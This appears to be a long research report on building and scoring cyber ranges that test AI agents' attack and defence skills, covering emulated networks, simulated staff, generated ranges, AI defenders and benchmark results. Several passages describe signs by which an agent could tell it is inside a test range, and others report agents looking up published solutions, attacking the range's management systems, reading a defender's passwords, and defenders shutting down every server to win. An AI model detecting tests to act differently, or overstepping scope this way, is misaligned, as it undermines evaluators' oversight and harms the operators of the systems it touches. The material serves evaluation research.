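An agent may also need to install software, so the range can include a package mirror, which is a copy of the collection from which an operating system downloads its programs. Linux distributions commonly sign their packages, so an unaltered copy passes the usual signature checks. Alternatively, the builder can install likely tools beforehand, and SEED has a command for this. The software should match the copied documentation. Linkletter found that Kathará's own installation instructions no longer worked on Ubuntu 24.04 because they relied on an outdated command. The real Internet has such mismatches too, so a range need not remove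 them all, but a careless copy could have far more.

### Background traffic

An attack would be trivial to detect on an otherwise silent network because it would be the only real activity, according to Cylab's *Simulate user activity with the GHOSTS framework*. GHOSTS is a Carnegie Mellon program that simulates staff using ordinary software. Wroclawski and colleagues proposed a traffic generator that lets the researcher choose which features must be realistic. It would measure those features in real logs, then either generate random traffic that fits them or replay a log so that those features match. This at least makes the researcher define "realistic", but Floyd and Paxson's warning about timing still applies to the replayed traffic.

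### The Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym

In *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) at the defence company Thales combined many of these layers in a small network to train AI defenders. Their gym runs Kathará inside a virtual machine so that several copies can run at once without interfering with one another.

The imitation company has two subnets. The outer one holds five ordinary users and two machines the attacker already controls. The inner one holds a name server, internal websites and a file server. Outside the company are an Internet provider, another name server, two public websites and the attacker's command server. Routing uses OSPF inside the company and BGP outside it. BGP does not extend to the inner subnet, and firewalls block outside traffic from reaching it. Traffic Control sets link conditions.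 Simulated users browse the web and open shared files at partly random intervals.

This Internet is very small, but the attack mainly needs it to provide a destination for stolen data and some ordinary browsing to hide the data in. Scripted attackers start from a compromised machine, explore the company network, break into an internal website, collect data, send it to the server outside and delete their traces.

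Hürten and colleagues recorded four sets of traffic and trained a neural network on each to sort connections into harmless traffic and four stages of attack. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision, P) with the share of attacks found (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

| Recorded traffic | Harmless share | Share using UDP | F1 of the baseline detector |
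|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 3 hours | 90.8% | 20.3% | 0.88 |
| More realistic pauses between actions | 98.5% | 17.9% | 0.82 |
| Longer recording, 5 hours | 90.7% | 20.0% | 0.83 |
| Unresolved name lookups | 98.9% | 90.5% | 0.27 |

In the last recording, browsers tried to send usage data to an outside service, but the company's name server could not resolve the service's name. Lookups for that name made up about 216,000 of the 238,000 connections. A detector trained on the baseline traffic performed far worse on this recording, although the attack was the same.

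The flood of lookups explains the drop much better than the rarity of attacks does, because attacks were almost as rare in the recording with more realistic pauses, where the detector did well. A detector trained on the flooded traffic also scored between 0.74 and 0.78 on traffic of the same kind, so the attacks were still detectable. Hürten and colleagues present the result as evidence that detectors transfer badly when the mix of traffic changes. It also shows that one missing service, which no user or attacker had asked for, can change the traffic of a whole network. They have not yet compared any of the recordings with traffic from a real company.

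The gym's software identifies attack packets by special headers added to web requests. The neural network received only statistics about each connection, but a language model playing the attacker might find these labels if it could read the packets.

### One web page, step by step

Suppose an agent controls an office computer in New York, in a range that uses GreyBox and TopGen. The agent requests a program's manual from the maker's website in Paris.

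The computer first sends the site's name to the company's resolver, which queries servers level by level, starting at the root. On the real Internet, different organisations run the servers at each level. In the range, one program answers for all of them, so an agent that queried them directly might find the same software version everywhere. A very fast answer from the root would be weak evidence of a simulation, because real resolvers can keep a local copy of the root's data. ISI runs a service that supports this, and its *About and Frequent Asked Questions* tells operators to expect answers in about 0 milliseconds. The signature is better evidence, because the real root's data is signed with a key that the range's builders do not have. An agent that checked the data against the published key would discover the substitution.

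Once it has the address, the computer sends packets through the company's firewall and across the backbone. A tool called traceroute lists the routers along the way, and GreyBox makes that list geographically plausible. But every website sits directly behind a backbone router, with no local provider or data centre in between. Replies also take a shortcut, because all the services run in one container that has an instant link to every backbone router and sends replies out through a shared gateway. The GreyBox documentation says the route back does not matter because traceroute shows only the way out, but the agent could still measure the round-trip time. If the gateway is near New York, the reply never crosses the simulated Atlantic, and the round trip could take little more than half as long as it should.

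Next, the agent's software checks that the certificate names the right site, has not expired and comes from a trusted authority. The check succeeds because the builder installed the range's own authority as a trusted one. If the agent looks at the issuer, it will find the same authority, unknown outside the range, on every site. This is weaker evidence that the agent is in a range than it seems, because many real companies replace certificates in this way to inspect their employees' encrypted traffic. That would not explain the certificates on a machine that supposedly belongs to the attacker and has its own Internet connection.

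Finally, the agent receives the page as it was on the day TopGen copied it. The news column may be months old, and logging in will not work. The agent would notice most of the earlier signs only if it looked for them, but it can come across these just by doing its job, most likely by following a link to a page that nobody copied.

### When the range lacks what the agent requests

No copy of the web is complete, so builders have to decide what the agent receives when it requests something the range does not have.

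| Reply | Realism | Repeatability | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Poor if most requests fail | Exact | Very low |
| Generic file | Right type, meaningless content | Exact only if the software fixes its random choices | Very low |
| Recorded reply | Exact, but only for the recorded request | Exact | Low, though recordings may contain private data |
| Frozen mirror | Good for reading, poor for search and logins | Exact as long as the copy stays the same | Low while the isolation holds |
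| Language model's reply | Convincing, but possibly false | Poor unless the software stores each reply | Low if the model runs inside the range |
| Live Internet through a filter | Highest | Poor, because websites change | Highest |

Refusing a request takes little effort, and an occasional refusal looks normal because real websites fail too. But refusals can have side effects, like the flood of lookups in the gym.

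*GHOSTS Content Servers Overview*, from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), explains why SEI wanted generic replies. With a fixed set of pages, simulated users have to know in advance which addresses exist, and somebody has to maintain the list. SEI's PANDORA server instead creates a random file of whatever type the user requests, such as a document, picture or video. This is enough for simulated users because they ignore the files' contents, but a language model reads them and may also notice that any address it invents returns a file. PANDORA can also return a prepared file at a chosen address, so builders can easily plant a document that the task needs.

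Recordings suit services that programs query, such as one that reports the latest version of a tool. The range saves a real exchange and returns the saved reply whenever it receives the same request. If the agent words its request differently, or the request includes the current time, it may not match any recording. A mirror covers more content because it holds whole sites, but it cannot perform the original servers' calculations.

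A language model can write a page for any web address. CMU SEI offers a component called Shadows that uses one to produce web pages, social media posts and documents. The generated text may be wrong, which can mislead the tester. If a generated manual describes a setting that the program does not have, the agent may fail because it followed the manual, and the tester may conclude that the agent lacked the skill. Storing each page keeps it the same in later runs but also preserves its errors.

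SEED is isolated by default, but it can also connect to the live Internet. The builder adds an autonomous system with a real organisation's number. Its router looks up the address blocks that the organisation announces on the real Internet and announces them inside the emulation. Packets for those addresses then leave the range, and the replies come back the same way. Du and Zeng call the result a "shadow Internet". It gives the agent real pages but also lets it act on real servers, so the builder needs strict egress rules, even for sites approved for downloads, because those sites may also accept uploads.

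A mirror of everything the task depends on, with all other requests refused, is probably the best choice for measuring what an agent can do. It is repeatable, nothing leaves the range, and the information that affects the score is real. The builder can find missing pages by logging every refused request during trial runs. But a newer model may request different pages, and the builder must then either leave it at a disadvantage or change the test between models. Generated pages make more sense when the agent must not notice that it is in a range, as long as the task doesn't depend on their accuracy.

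### Reserved names and addresses

A range also needs names for its fictional companies, and an invented name may already belong to someone. In one of the 2026 cases, a fictional company shared its name with a real one. *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) had already warned that an invented domain ending might later come into real use, and that test software could escape from its testbed onto the real Internet. It reserved the endings .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost, as well as example.com, example.net and example.org. No real company can operate under a .test name, so a stray command aimed at one should not reach a real system.

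*Special-Use Domain Names* (Cheshire and Krochmal, 2013) sets out how software should treat reserved domain names. By default, resolvers should immediately answer that a .test name does not exist, so the builder has to configure the range's resolver to give a real answer. Names under .invalid should never work, so a simulated company can't use them. The name example.org has a live website, which explains that the name is reserved and that nobody can register it, so a request for it that escaped the range would reach a real server.

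Addresses raise the same problem. *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) lists three blocks of 256 addresses each for use in written examples. These addresses should never appear on the public Internet, and network operators should filter them out, so other networks' filters might stop a packet that escaped from a range. But Arkko and colleagues state that the blocks are "not for local use", and 768 addresses are too few for a large emulated Internet. The gym gives its company's machines addresses from a block that anyone may use on a private network. This is normal inside a company, but such an address would look wrong on a supposedly public website.

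Cheshire and Krochmal mention that an isolated network can use any ordinary addresses, including those that already belong to someone else. TopGen gives the websites it copies the same addresses as the originals. This makes the copies convincing, but if the isolation fails, an attack on a copy may reach the real site.

Reserved names are safer, but an agent may infer from them that it is in a test. Language models have seen these names in many manuals and exercises, and a bank whose domain ends in .test does not look real. A builder can avoid this problem by registering an ordinary-looking name and putting no machines behind it on the real Internet. Nobody else can then use the name, and stray requests for it do not reach a machine. The builder has to do this for every fictional company and renew the registrations for as long as anyone uses the range. Registration does not solve the problem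 of IP addresses, and the builder still has to check that no real company trades under the same name.

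## Building the organisation the agent works in

A registered name gives an imitation company a place on the emulated Internet, but the builder still has to fill the company with machines, accounts, files and people. These contents determine what a test can measure. For example, a test can't measure how carefully an agent reads old email if the company has no email.

### Machines, accounts and clues

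Companies usually run a mixture of operating systems, and breaking into a Windows desktop takes different knowledge from breaking into a Linux web server. They also divide their networks. If every office computer in a range can reach the payroll database, the agent never has to find one that can. Accounts should differ in what they can open, so that it matters whose password the agent finds. An accountant's login should open the finance folder and little else, while an administrator's should open almost everything.

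Documents have to be consistent with the rest of the simulated organisation. Suppose a page on the company's internal wiki mentions that payroll has moved to a new file server. The server's name has to lead to a real machine, and the person who wrote the page needs an account with suitable permissions. If the page is two years old, any password on it should probably have stopped working. If a builder sets up each machine separately, these details can conflict even when every machine is configured correctly.

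One of the eight ranges from Fudan University tests whether an agent can find and use such clues. The agent has to break into the wiki, find a login there for the server that holds the company's source code, and read the code to discover a weakness in another program. Liu and colleagues found that agents broke into the wiki but got no further because they didn't search it systematically, a failing that would not have been visible with an empty wiki.

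False leads make a range more realistic, because most machines on a real network are no use to an attacker. The eight Fudan ranges, built with help from six security experts, contain 156 machines, of which 43 are part of the intended attack and 113 are decoys. Agents wasted many steps on machines with no weakness and repeatedly set off honeypots, which are traps that look like ordinary services and alert the defenders.

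In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of surrounding machines affects an agent's success by placing identical three-step attacks in networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. From the smallest network to the largest, the success rate fell by about ten percentage points for each of four models (from 60.8% to 50.2% for the best), while the number of tool calls rose by 51% to 74%. Some of the drop in success may be due to lack of time rather than confusion, because each run was limited to about an hour and, on the largest network, the median run took roughly that long for three of the models.

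Abandoned accounts, outdated notes and forgotten backups have a similar effect, because they give the agent more to read, some of it wrong. Two commercial exercises described below also contain malware left over from an earlier break-in.

### Why AISI chose virtual machines

AISI runs a hypervisor on powerful physical servers and builds each range from virtual machines inside it. This lets the builders choose almost any operating system, arrange the network as they like and install unpatched commercial software fairly safely. AISI's testing framework, Inspect, already supported small networks of containers, but Ghanem explained that even if AISI had added software to imitate firewalls between them, it would still have struggled to run anything other than Linux or to install realistic monitoring.

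Simulating an organisation takes much more work than setting up a typical capture-the-flag challenge, where an engineer only has to connect the agent's container to the target's. A range needs firewalls, several operating systems, monitoring tools and a way to check that an attack had its intended effect. If the target is a factory, the range may also have to imitate its industrial controllers. Ghanem gave no cost figures, but a server can hold fewer virtual machines than containers, and virtual machines usually take longer to reset.

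Containers are still a reasonable choice when every target runs on Linux. Jiang and colleagues used them to build 1,840 candidate ranges, and it took 16 minutes on average to start one and attempt the whole attack for the first time.

### Simulated staff

GHOSTS, the Carnegie Mellon program that supplies background activity, can also give each simulated employee a persona. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes the use of GHOSTS in an imitation industrial network. The builders decided what each kind of employee would know, when they would act, how long each action would take and whom they would deal with. The five roles were an ordinary user and an attack victim in the office, the same two in the plant, and a user in the engineering department.

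Recent versions of GHOSTS can use generative AI to choose what simulated users do, which makes them less predictable but also makes the test differ from run to run. The simulated users of Hürten and colleagues are a compromise. A settings file sets how active each user is and how they divide their time between websites and shared files, and their behaviour varies randomly only within those limits.

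Simulated staff also need believable conversations and documents. *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range* (Dey, Costé and colleagues, 2021) combines software that operates each employee's computer from outside with models that write this material. The models help builders prepare consistent activity across the whole organisation, so that an email about a budget can have a budget attached.

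Some attacks can't work without simulated staff. A phishing email needs somebody to open it, and stealing an administrator's login as it is typed requires an administrator who logs in. In one of the commercial exercises, the attacking agent sent 21 phishing emails and got nowhere, partly because no user interacted with them, so the exercise didn't test how good the emails were. Ghanem said that AISI's early ranges also didn't evaluate whether an agent could exploit a network's users.

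Defenders need staff in the range as well. The Swedish incident-response study found that ordinary work adds to the false alarms. Also, if there are no staff, nobody is inconvenienced when a defender shuts down a server.

The platform in *ACTING* (2026) includes users who respond to social engineering according to profiles, such as "basic" or "advanced" computer user. This makes phishing possible but leaves its success rate up to the designer. If n employees each open a malicious attachment with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does so is

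1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 40 simulated employees independently has a probability p of falling for an agent's email, the chance that at least one does is 87% when p is 5% and 33% when p is 1%. Without evidence for p, a tester can compare two agents' emails only if the simulated staff read them, and the result still depends on how gullible the staff are.

*PHASE* (2025) notes that there was no standard way to measure how closely simulated users resemble people. It proposes a classifier that labels network traffic as human or non-human. Such a measure would help to test a detector that sees only traffic. However, an agent that has taken over an employee's computer can also read the employee's email, and traffic analysis does not assess whether that email is realistic.

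### Hand-built and generated ranges

Experts can build coherent ranges, but only a few. An agent may also have seen a published range in training, or a developer may have tuned a scaffold to it. Generators address both problems by producing many ranges from a specification.

*Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) describes a generator that starts with a list of the systems a company should have and rules for how they connect. The list might include an office network, a group of web services and a login service that both of them need. A solver finds arrangements that obey the rules. The generator then adds a storyline, using a method from video games in which locks close off parts of the network and keys open them. In a range, a key might be a password, and the lock a firewall that its owner can reconfigure.

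The order in which the generator places the keys guarantees that the agent can reach them. Let R₀ be the part of the network where the agent starts. At each step the generator

1. picks a lock on the edge of Rᵢ,
2. puts its key somewhere inside Rᵢ, and
3. adds whatever the lock was closing off, which gives Rᵢ₊₁.

Therefore, no key can be behind the lock it opens. The generator can turn the resulting network into virtual machines or a simulation. Skandylas and Asplund have released 100,000 sample networks.

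A route on a diagram may fail on real machines. A program might work alone but lack a tool it needs in its new location, or a firewall might block a reply that an attack depends on. Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by having AI agents carry out the attacks. An agent first tried to break into each vulnerable program separately and record what access the attack required and gave. This worked for 239 of 257 programs. The software then looked for combinations in which each attack gave the access the next one required. An attack that only lets the agent read files, for instance, can't precede one that requires it to run commands. Of 23,789 combinations, 1,840 passed this check. Another agent, given the earlier notes, then attempted the whole attack on each finished range and succeeded on 1,148.

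Of 200 candidates examined closely, 190 started all their machines and services correctly, but the agent completed the attack in only 120, even with retries. Without that last step, the generator would have kept 70 more ranges that nobody had shown to be solvable. A second model solved 12 of 150 ranges that the first had failed, so some rejected ranges do work. The method probably also favours easier ranges, because it keeps only those that its own agent can finish.

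*ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) lets users describe a range in ordinary language. A language model proposes the network and the exercise, and conventional software then matches each proposed component to an installed one. If the software finds no match, or if two steps depend on each other, it reports the error and stops. After starting the range, it checks that permitted connections work and forbidden ones fail.

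Without this system, GPT-5.6 produced usable network definitions for 4 of 50 requests, or 41 when it was given detailed instructions and examples. With the system, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8, a much smaller model, each produced 50. When Acosta and colleagues started those networks, 47 of GPT-5.6's and 46 of Qwen3.8's passed every check the first time.

They also report that all 226 ranges in a separate collection passed. But the software automatically solves only certain kinds of step. Of the 867 steps in the collection, 457 involve breaking into vulnerable software, and it leaves those to the participant or another tool. Many of Jiang and colleagues' ranges started correctly but never yielded a completed attack, so passing these checks doesn't prove that every step can be solved.

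None of this testing checks whether the company makes sense. Ghanem objected that generated ranges lack a coherent story, and that objection still applies in part. When Skandylas and Asplund's generator has no better option for a key, it uses a router login. Acosta and colleagues do better, with chat logs, support tickets and notes whose contents lead to the next step, but their generator ensures only that each clue works. It doesn't give the company a history that explains why the clue is there.

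Generated ranges are better for controlled comparisons, such as Jiang and colleagues' test of network size, whose networks would have taken experts a very long time to build by hand, while hand-built ranges are better for testing whether an agent can understand an unfamiliar organisation. A designer could also write the story and the important documents, then let a generator vary the machines around them.

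### Who defends the network

Many ranges, including Zero Energy, AISI's hardest in 2026, have no defenders. This makes results easier to interpret, but the results only show what an agent can do unopposed.

Automated protection is the simplest addition. Some of the Fudan ranges run antivirus software, though when it deleted an attacking agent's file, the agent could alter the file and quickly regain access. The software follows fixed rules, so every agent faces the same obstacle. In selected ranges, Liu and colleagues added a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins, so an agent has to weigh speed against the risk of being noticed.

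Human responders are more realistic, but they are expensive, get tired and differ from one another. The Swedish study had only five responders. AI defenders can work on every run, but their behaviour also varies from run to run, and they may do more damage than the attacker.

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) guards against that damage. Language-model agents propose changes to an emulated network that runs the real software of commercial firewalls, switches and routers. The researchers then repeat the original attack and count a change as a success only if the attack makes less progress and the network still passes two checks, one of a local connection and one of a web request. A team of agents with separate roles succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools. The attack follows a script and can't adapt, which makes the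 effect of each change clear, but the results may overstate how well the changes would work against an attacking AI agent.

### *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put AI attackers and defenders in the same networks. They argue that ranges without defenders are becoming too easy, and that adding defenders will keep ranges hard because better models help both sides. In their main result, defenders cut attackers' success from 41–100% to 0–55%.

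Six of the nine authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops the scaffold and one of the models in the study. The other three work for CYBER RANGES, which sells exercises to armed forces, governments and companies. Both firms stand to gain if customers want AI defenders in ranges. The paper declares no competing interests.

The team first tested the attackers on two undefended commercial training labs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found all 5 flags in the smaller one in 77 minutes. In the larger one, Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 of 27. Another run found 19, but the team disallowed five because the agent had looked up published solutions. On eight networks from MHBench, an open-source range platform, Opus 4.6 found 67 of 164 flags in one-hour sessions. Alias Robotics' smaller model, alias2-mini, found none.

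Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. On two of the MHBench networks, the team tried a defender on a single machine, a separate defender on every machine, and one central defender controlling all of them. The team tested both Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini as defenders.

| Flags captured in one hour | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defender on every machine | Central defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
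| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on one machine achieved little because the attacker could usually go through another machine with the same weakness. The range of 18 to 21 covers three defender positions and both defending models.

The other two networks were exercises from CYBER RANGES. One imitated a technology company with about 20 machines, and the other imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them. The defender knew the network, had administrators' passwords and started half an hour before the attacker.

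| Machines fully compromised | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company (13 found by the attacker) | 6 in 5 h 4 min; 11 in 4 h 11 min | 6 in 12 h 9 min | 11 in 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare provider and agency (15 expected) | 3 in 4 h 10 min; 8 in 11 h 24 min; 3 in 10 h 5 min; 16 in 22 h 18 min | 0 in 6 h 53 min | 0 in 4 h 39 min |

At the technology company, the Opus 4.6 defender changed every employee's password but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found the new passwords in a record of the defender's commands. This realistic mistake was possible only because the range included working security tools. alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but later locked itself out of its own machine.

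The headline leaves out many of the defended results. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report one result for each of 20 combinations of network, defensive strategy and defending model, and the attacker scored zero in ten of them. The figure of 55% apparently comes from the technology company, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. In the remaining nine combinations, it captured between 60% and 85% of the available flags or machines. None of the combinations was repeated, so nobody can tell how much of any difference was due to chance.

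The comparisons with undefended runs are also weaker than they look. In one undefended attack on the technology company, the attacker also ended with six machines, after some workstations crashed, so the clearer effect of the Opus 4.6 defender was to make the attack take about three times as long. In the other exercise, the attacker took 16 machines without opposition, but only after about 48 hours spread over several sessions. The defended runs ended within seven hours, when the attacker had stopped making progress. In an undefended session of similar length, the attacker had taken three machines. When alias2-mini defended, it put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and other protections already in the exercise kept the attacker out.

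On the 30-machine network, the defenders with perfect scores made every server unreachable, which would stop a real company from working. The study had no simulated staff to complain and no penalty for lost service, so switching everything off would have earned the same score. Frydman and colleagues' connection checks would have rejected such a defence. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the defenders look better at detection than they were.

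Adding a second agent also created problems for the testers. When defenders blocked its route, the attacker turned to the range's own management systems and the defender's machine, and the team had to declare these out of scope. In one run, the attacker read the defender's instructions, including administrators' passwords, on a computer both agents were using. The team then gave each agent a separate machine.

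The claim that such ranges stay hard as models improve is about attackers and defenders improving together. Let s(a, d) be the attacker's success rate when model a attacks and model d defends. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure s(g, g) for several generations of model g and see whether it stays well away from both 0% and 100%. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues didn't test this, because they measured s for only one attacking model and two defending ones.

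Some of their results even count against it. As an attacker, alias2-mini captured no flags on MHBench, yet it defended the two networks there about as well as Opus 4.6. If a much weaker model can already block every attack, a stronger defender can't do better, but a stronger attacker might still find a way in. A range where the defender always wins is also as uninformative as one that every attacker can beat, because weak and fairly good attackers all score zero.

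Upgrading the defender along with the attacker also makes the attacker's progress hard to measure. An attacker whose score stays at 40% for two years may have improved a great deal against a defender that improved just as much. To measure that progress, testers would have to keep one version of the defender unchanged, and attackers might eventually outgrow that version too.

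## Setting the task and scoring a run

To compare two scores, testers have to use the same version of the defender and the same rules for where the agent starts, what it should achieve, which tools and hints it gets, when a run ends and what counts as success. Two teams that choose these differently can get very different scores from the same model on the same network.

### Where the agent starts and what it knows

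Liu and colleagues divide an attack into two stages and score them separately. In the first, web exploitation, the agent gets a website's address and looks for weaknesses in the site. This stage uses 15 real web applications, such as WordPress, with 110 vulnerabilities. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 were zero-days (flaws not yet publicly known), and the team planted the other 36. In the second stage, post-exploitation, the agent breaks into an entry machine and spreads through an imitation company network. This stage uses the eight Fudan ranges, which have 156 internal machines.

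AISI starts the agent inside the network on *The Last Ones*, so a high score there doesn't show that the agent could have got in from outside. *The Last Ones* also has a single final goal, whereas Fudan tells the agent to take over as many machines as it can and explains that reaching many usually earns more than fully controlling one. An agent that tried to do the same on *The Last Ones* could waste much of its budget.

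Every AI system in the Fudan tests had the same attack machine, with common security tools, short instructions for using them and permission to install more. Each had up to 150 steps for a website or 500 for a network, and at most two hours for either. The time limit probably affected some systems more than others. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, averaged 111 minutes per network, close to the limit, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 85.

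Liu and colleagues also tested three levels of help. At the lowest level, the agent got only the address of the website or of the network's entry points. At the middle level, it also got the locations of the website's vulnerable pages or a map of the network. At the highest level, it also got the type of each web vulnerability or details of known weaknesses in the network.

GPT-5.5 found 16% of the web vulnerabilities without help, 32% when it knew the pages and 33% when it also knew the types, so most of the difficulty was in finding the right page. Without help, it found 35% of the vulnerabilities that were two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. On the networks, it scored 32% without help, 33% with the map and 46% at the third level of help. The map hardly helped because the agent still had to work out what to attack on each machine and how to get there.

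### Checking that an attack worked

A model can be wrong about whether its attack succeeded, so the Fudan software checks for the attack's effects instead of trusting the agent's report. The agent has to return a random string that the testers stored in a website's database to show that it can read the database. It has to create a file with a given name on a machine to show that it controls the machine. If the task requires full control, the file has to go in a folder that only an administrator can write to. The software regularly checks each machine for these files. The rules exclude files that an agent places by tampering with the container software that runs the range.

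If a website has two flaws that expose its database, the random string alone can't show which one the agent used. The software therefore also compares the address the agent attacked with the one in the reference solution. This prevents an agent from getting credit for the wrong vulnerability, but the agent also gets no credit for finding an unlisted one. When GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image and video workflows, people had to confirm it by hand. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may also miss valid alternative routes through a network.

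The table gives the results without hints. "Average" is the mean of three attempts, and "any" counts an item as solved if at least one of the three succeeded.

| Model and scaffold | Web, average | Web, any | Network, average | Network, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
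| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The network percentages fit a total of 41 items that the software could credit, so GPT-5.5's 31.7% would be 13 of them. The percentages are not out of all 156 machines, most of which are decoys. A single combined score would have hidden that GPT-5.5 was less than two points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on the websites but scored more than twice as high on the networks.

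Each row's result also depends on the scaffold the model ran in. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models, and might have done better in another scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 refused on safety grounds to continue in 12 network runs, and Liu and colleagues left those runs out of its score. That makes sense for estimating what the model can do, but an estimate of how much help an ordinary user would get should count the refusals as failures. All six models date from the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

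### Complete attacks and partial progress

An all-or-nothing score counts only the runs in which the agent reaches the final goal. It is easy to understand, but on a hard range every model may score zero for a long time, even as models steadily improve. Milestones give credit for intermediate steps, so testers can see that improvement. But an average over milestones can make two very different agents look the same.

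Suppose an attack has ten steps and the agent gets the stolen data out only at the tenth. Two invented agents have four runs each:

| | Steps completed in each run | Average | Thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent B | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 5 | 2 |

Agent A has never stolen anything, while Agent B succeeds half the time. A 50% success rate is enough for an attacker who can try again, because if the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 87.5%.

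The comparison changes if harm can occur earlier. If the fifth step lets the attacker read everyone's email, Agent A does that damage in every run and Agent B in only half. How often an agent reaches each harmful point is therefore worth reporting alongside its average.

### *The Last Ones*

AISI reports both kinds of score for *The Last Ones*. The final goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company network. The network has four subnets and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

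The attack has 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones. The agent has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar programs function (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). It has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and some others. When the record of a run becomes too long for the model to read at once, a summary replaces the older part. The agent learns from the software whether it has completed the whole task, but not which steps have earned credit.

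Progress is the number of steps completed, or the share of the 32 steps completed. Every step counts equally, although some presumably take far more skill than others. The milestones mark the main stages of the attack.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, doing so in three of its ten runs. AISI reports that it averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of them, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. Mythos Preview's incomplete runs therefore got only slightly further than Opus 4.6's average, and most of its lead came from the three complete runs. Readers can see this only if they have both the average and the number of complete attacks.

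AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview to people comparing different versions. The earlier version was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks and the later one was much better, which fits AISI's results.

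The newer version also completed 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, AISI's range with industrial control equipment, which no model had finished before. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the equipment. An all-or-nothing score of zero would have made it look unable to attack industrial systems, when it hadn't got far enough to be tested on them.

The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did best on *The Last Ones* in later tests, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. The same round included GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the leading closed models across its cyber tests, but further behind on the ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 separate cyber tasks but scored below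 the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on *The Last Ones*, which supports AISI's decision to add ranges to its tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, CAISI, also placed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, well below the most recent leading models on *The Last Ones*.

By then *The Last Ones* separated the best models less clearly than before, and AISI later built harder ranges such as Zero Energy.

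### How the budget changes the score

The most capable models had up to 100 million tokens for each run on *The Last Ones*. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range on less than 30 million. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks by Mythos Preview and might have concluded that it couldn't carry one out.

McFadyen and colleagues looked at how common this problem is. They tested models on software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, with budgets far above the usual ones, and added AISI's existing results from *The Last Ones* and 71 capture-the-flag challenges. To judge whether a score was still rising when the budget ran out, they calculated

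growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Growth is the estimated number of percentage points a tenfold larger budget would add if the score kept rising at the same rate. For example, if a model completes 60% of the steps with 50 million tokens and 63% with 100 million, the growth is 3 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treated a score as level if the growth was below 1 point.

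All ten models examined on the capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, and three of the five examined on *The Last Ones* were still improving at 100 million. Those scores are therefore lower bounds on what the models could do. The oldest of the five, Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newest, the newer version of Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high share of the 32 steps.

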